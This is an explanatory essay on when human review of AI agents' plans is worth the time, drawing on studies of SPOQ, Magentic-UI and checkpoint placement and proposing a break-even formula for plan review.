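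### Human help with planning in SPOQ

SPOQ is a method for having several coding agents build software together. It splits a project into tasks of one to four hours, works out which tasks depend on others, and runs independent tasks at the same time. Language models score the plan before work starts and the code afterwards.

Carbowitz and Kumar, who developed the method, had it carry out four programming projects in two ways. In one condition nobody took part in the planning, and in the other a human reviewed and refined the plan. They report four runs of each project, which makes 16 per condition:

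| | No human | Human helped plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests passed | 96.5% | 99.75% |
| Defects per task | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Security issues found at the end | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Rounds of rework | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Lines of code changed in rework | 6 | 104 |

With a human involved, the agents did two and a half times as much rework and changed about 18 times as many lines. The software may therefore have improved because the agents corrected more of their finished code, not because the plan was better. According to the paper, the two conditions differed only in planning, so the extra rework is hard to explain.

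Another experiment in the same paper casts more doubt on the 96.5%. It tested the complete SPOQ method on the same four projects, and the software also passed 99.75% of its tests, although the description mentions no human. If nobody helped, then pass rates differed as much between two sets of runs without a human as between runs with and without one. If somebody did help, the defect rate of 0.20 is oddly far from 0.03.

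The pass rate is also a weak measure of quality, because the agents seem to write the tests themselves. When the researchers repeated that experiment with a smaller model, two of the three methods scored zero because the agents hadn't written any tests. A human who asks for more demanding tests could therefore lower the pass rate while improving the software.

A smaller comparison tested plan review more directly, because it scored the plans without running them. Human review raised the share of requirements covered by the smaller model's plans from 89% to 95%, and reduced errors in task order from 1.25 to 0.75 per plan. The reviewer added missing edge cases and split up tasks that depended on each other. These results rest on only one plan per project in each condition.

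Carbowitz and Kumar give only a general estimate of two to three hours of overhead for a ten-task project. That includes writing the plan and the task descriptions, so review alone should take less. If the whole overhead were human time and prevented 0.44 defects per task, people would spend 27 to 41 minutes for each defect prevented. That would be worthwhile for a bug that takes an afternoon to track down, but not for a typo. Carbowitz and Kumar advise against using SPOQ for projects with fewer than five tasks or less than about four hours of work.

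### Simulated users and real people in Magentic-UI

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, tested the web-browsing agent of that name on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, file reading and programming. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the "user" who helped it was also a language model:

| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
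| None | 30.3% |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve the question | 51.9% |

The simulated user gave feedback on the plan, helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how much each kind of help contributed, so feedback on the plan might have added a lot or almost nothing. The user with notes supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, and those answers alone could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained.

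The stronger model may have helped no more as a reviewer than it would have as the agent. When o4-mini ran the whole system without a user, it answered 42.5% of GAIA's test questions correctly. Those questions were different from the 162, so the close match may be partly luck.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. For planning, I think the results are at least as likely to overstate that value.

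The simulated user with notes read every plan and had a correct one to compare it with, but a real user may skim the plan and usually has no correct version.

The paper's study with 12 real people has no comparison group. It appears to draw on the same sessions as the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which people ordered a pizza and looked up the price of aquarium passes. Seven participants edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't adopt their changes, and three found it excessive to approve a plan again right after asking for the change.

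Reviewing a plan lets users add preferences, a benefit that isn't measured by counting the errors they catch. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop charger and gets a plan to look on Amazon. The plan is reasonable, but the user may know that only the manufacturer's site sells the official charger.

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* offers a way to measure this benefit. Its participants used a spreadsheet agent with and without a mode that presents a plan. The researchers recorded whether people stated each requirement unprompted, in reply to a question, after reading the plan, or only after seeing the changed spreadsheet. Stating a requirement at the plan stage saves a round of rework if the user would otherwise have noticed it only in the result.

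### Eight minutes to repair a plan

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He and colleagues, 13 staff members at a research lab spent a little over eight minutes on each question when repairing plans. They got the right final answer for 71% of questions with the basic editor and 64% with the advanced one.

Eight minutes is a long time for some of these questions. One was how much profit a man made on a house he bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000, if the repairs raised its value by 150%. Most people could work that out with a calculator in a minute or two. Since nobody in the study answered the questions without the agent, we can't tell whether supervising it saved any time.

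According to the conference's summary of the paper by He and colleagues, trade-offs between effort, control and risk determine when this kind of supervision is worthwhile. The evidence for this is how participants chose to edit plans, and it doesn't establish how many minutes of review are worthwhile. Participants found manual edits predictable but laborious. Asking the model to rewrite the whole plan was easy, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice", because the rewrite could ruin parts that already worked. People therefore made small fixes by hand when they knew what was wrong.

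Ten of the 13 cleaned up the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix, which makes sense when a failed run is quick and harmless.

### When to interrupt an agent that is already working

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out the cost of checking in more detail, although they studied checks during execution and not plan review. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each, such as booking a hotel. Most of the 40 trials followed the same cycle:

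1. Confirm: the user looks at the result and decides whether it is right.
2. Diagnose: if it isn't, the user goes back through the steps to find the first wrong one.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: the user waits while the agent repeats the work from that step.

The researchers built a model that uses this cycle to decide where to put checks. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next look at step *j*. If step *k* succeeds with probability *q*ₖ, the chance that the whole stretch is right is

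*q*ᵢ₊₁ × *q*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *q*ⱼ.

Each check takes the user time to confirm. If the steps since the last check contain an error, the user also has to inspect each step up to the first wrong one, explain the correction and wait for the agent to redo the rest. The model weights the time for each possible position of the first error by its probability and adds the expected time for the remainder of the task. It then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

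More reliable agents need far fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three and redoing one takes ten. In their model, checking after nearly every step is fastest if each step succeeds 70% of the time or less. At 99%, checking only at the end is fastest, even though about 15% of runs would still contain an error, because earlier checks would take more time than they saved.

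In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with checks where the model had put them and once with only a final check. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Afterwards, 39 people preferred the extra checks, seven preferred only a final check and two had no preference.

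The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its error early and by 2% when it made it in the middle. They added 4.5% when the error came late.

The 13.5% average saving is probably too high for ordinary use. Each participant did six trials with an error and one without, and the error-free trial had no counterpart for comparison, so the average seems to cover only runs in which something went wrong. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks only add time. At the success rates the researchers used in their model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and with a better agent most would have none.

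Waiting for the agent also made up 78% of the total time. Real users can do something else while they wait, so a redo would take less of their own time than it did in the experiment. But a check that interrupts other work may delay that work by more than the few seconds the check takes.

The large saving for early errors is encouraging for plan review, which comes earlier than any of these checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting users review a plan, since early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. But their model can't be used to judge when that is worthwhile, because it treats everything as correct before the first step, so its recommendations never include a check there.

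### A break-even rule for plan review

A simpler calculation covers the plan itself. On average, review saves time if

*p* × *d* × *f* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *H*.

The left side is the time that review saves by preventing failures. The right side is the time spent reading, plus the time lost when a reviewer damages a sound plan. The values in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

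| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Chance that the plan has a serious flaw | 0.2 |
| *d* | Detection rate | 0.5 |
| *f* | Share of caught flaws that the user fixes correctly | 0.8 |
| *L* | Minutes that a failure costs | 60 |
| *t* | Minutes that the review takes | 2 |
| *h* | Chance of damaging a sound plan | 0.1 |
| *H* | Minutes that the damage costs | 20 |

Review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes per plan and takes 2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.6 minutes, for an average net saving of 1.2 minutes. If the detection rate halves to 25%, review saves only 2.4 minutes, which is less than the time it takes. In this example, review breaks even at a detection rate of 37.5%.

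*L* should measure the loss from a failure after taking into account the user's other checks. If the user would look at the result anyway and spot the problem at once, *L* is little more than the time needed to run the task again. In Magentic-UI's tests on web tasks, the median failed run took just under four minutes. With *L* that low and the other values unchanged, the benefit is 19 seconds per plan, which is less than many people need to read one.

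*p* should count only flaws that would cause a failure. *The Default Trap* (2026) compared agents that received no plan with agents that received one of two plans with different priorities. In one group working on retail tasks, the plans reliably changed what the agent looked up first, but its success rate was 80% without a plan and 78% or 76% with one. Across twelve such comparisons, the change in success ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero. A reviewer who made a sensible-looking change to the order of the lookups would probably not have improved the success rate.

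The rule understates the benefit of review because it leaves out the preferences that users add when they read a plan. It also understates the time review takes, since it doesn't count revisions made after a false alarm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, repairs and damage roughly cancelled out, so review could not have justified any reading time.

### Failures that nobody can undo

The charity secretary can't take back an invitation sent to people who had asked the charity to stop writing, so rework time is a poor measure of that failure. The rule can still be used if *L* is instead the time the secretary would be willing to work to undo the mistake. If that is ten hours, *L* is 600 minutes and the benefit rises from 4.8 minutes to 48, while the time spent on review stays at 3.6 minutes. Review would still be worth the time if only one plan in 50 were flawed.

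But a review can be worth the time and still let most flawed plans through. If the secretary caught 50% of the flawed plans and fixed 80% of those correctly, only 40% of the flawed plans would be corrected. If 20 of every 100 plans were flawed, 12 would still go ahead with the flaw.

A bad edit can also be irreversible. For example, the secretary might delete an opt-out step that looked redundant. If every damaging edit were that serious, *H* would be 600 as well, and the total loss from review would rise to 50 minutes, slightly more than the benefit. Most bad edits do less harm, but a product that lets people change plans for risky tasks should make such deletions hard to miss.

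A safeguard just before actions like these is a useful addition to plan review. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a language model judges those that are possibly irreversible. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought to be. The charity could also use mailing software that blocks messages to anyone on the opt-out list, which would work even if nobody read the plan.

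### When agents make fewer planning errors

He and colleagues had three language models write plans for the same 200 questions. Putting their error rates into the example, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Model | Faulty plans out of 200 | Benefit of review | Cost of review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 6.1 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 3.4 min | 3.7 min |
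| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.6 min | 4.0 min |

Review saves time overall for the oldest model, takes about as much time as it saves for the second and wastes more than three minutes per plan for the third. With these values, it stops saving time overall once fewer than about 15% of plans are flawed. For GPT-5-mini, a failure would have to waste more than six and a half hours to justify reading every plan.

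Current models are even stronger, but people also give them harder tasks, so the share of flawed plans in daily use may not have fallen as far as it did on a fixed set of questions. Each failure may also waste far more time, because an agent that misunderstands a request may work alone for a day instead of stopping after four minutes. Plan review could therefore become a waste of time for short tasks but remain worthwhile for long ones.

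Detection probably gets harder too as flaws become rarer and subtler, which would reduce the benefit further.

### One person supervising many agents

The rule works only if the reviewer has two minutes for each plan, and a person supervising many agents does not. Carbowitz and Kumar describe an engineer who directs six sessions of Claude Code and completes 50 to 100 tasks a day, and they estimate that specifying a task takes five to ten minutes. Writing the specifications would therefore take between 4 and 17 hours a day, so the engineer would have to leave much of this work to the agents. Reading 100 plans for two minutes each would take more than three hours.

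Someone in this position has to choose which plans to read. A sensible way is to rank them by the time that each minute of reading would save:

(*p* × *d* × *f* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *h* × *H*) ÷ *t*.

The plan in the original example scores 1.6. A plan with only a 2.5% chance of a flaw scores about 2.0 if its failure would waste 600 minutes, so it should be reviewed first. A supervisor who ranked plans only by how likely they were to be wrong would review these two in the opposite order.

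People may also check each plan less carefully as they read more of them, since participants in the study by He and colleagues became less careful as they tired. If the supervisor in the example tired in the same way, their detection rate could fall below the break-even rate of 37.5% by the end of the day.

Agents also sit idle while they wait for a reply. A plan that takes two minutes to read may go unread for half an hour, and the rule leaves out that delay. Carbowitz and Kumar recommend a time limit for human replies, after which an agent can skip the task, abandon it or go ahead. Going ahead is risky because it amounts to automatic approval when the supervisor is busiest.

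### Questions, later checks and automatic reviewers

Answering a clarifying question is easier for users than reviewing a plan, because they don't have to discover what is missing. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted more questions when a task was underspecified. One said that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about budget and diet. Two would rather answer several questions at once than be interrupted repeatedly.

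*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent checks its plan for ambiguity before carrying it out. The agent asks the user only about unresolved choices with real consequences, and it does so before starting any work that depends on the answer.

However, questions help only with gaps that the agent notices. The charity secretary's request was clear about people who had opted out, so an agent that forgot them would have had no reason to ask about them. But the plan gave the secretary a chance to see the omission.

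Checks during and after execution can catch errors that don't exist yet when the user reads the plan. In one task from *From Review to Reuse* (2026), the agent had to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones. A plan to read the existing reviews and then add the new ones would have looked fine. Participants could find such errors by comparing the output with the request, or by rerunning a step and comparing the results.

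For a quick task that is easy to undo, users should probably spend their time reviewing the result rather than the plan, since most will look at the result anyway. On a long task, users who wait for the result won't find a misunderstanding until the agent has done all the work. A check after the first few steps may then be a good compromise, given how much time Zhou and colleagues' participants saved on early errors.

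A language model can also review the plan. In SPOQ's other experiment, software passed 95% of its tests when only the code was checked and 99.75% with the full method, which added a check of the plan. Rounds of rework fell from 1.75 to 1. The full method also organised the work differently, so these gains can't all be credited to the plan check, and it is unclear whether a human was involved.

He and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-5.4 play the part of a user giving feedback on GPT-3.5 Turbo's 51 faulty plans. After the whole plan was rewritten, about 20 of the 51 (39%) led to the right answer. This is almost the same as the 40% that the human reviewer in the example catches and fixes, and it takes none of the user's time. But all 51 plans were faulty, so the test can't show how often the model would have spoiled a sound one.

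A model could also screen plans and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose 2.5% of all plans are flawed, but 20% of flagged plans are. In the example, reading every plan would waste time, but reading the flagged ones would be worth the time. The user would still miss any flaw the model missed, so a person should review all plans for irreversible actions.

### Comparisons nobody has run

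Nobody appears to have measured all the rule's quantities for the same agent and users. Where figures for detection rates, repair rates and reading times exist, they come from different studies, often of models that few people still use. The chance of damaging a sound plan is especially uncertain for current agents.

The most useful missing experiment would randomly assign professionals doing their own work either to review an agent's plans or to skip that review. A third group could spend the same amount of time checking the finished work, which would show whether reviewing the plan is the better use of that time. No experiment seems to have varied how many agents one person supervises and measured how many flawed plans that person approves.

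A company that already logs how long users take to respond to a plan could run part of this experiment with little extra work. With users' consent, it could skip the approval step for a random share of low-risk plans and compare how often people undo or redo the work in each group.
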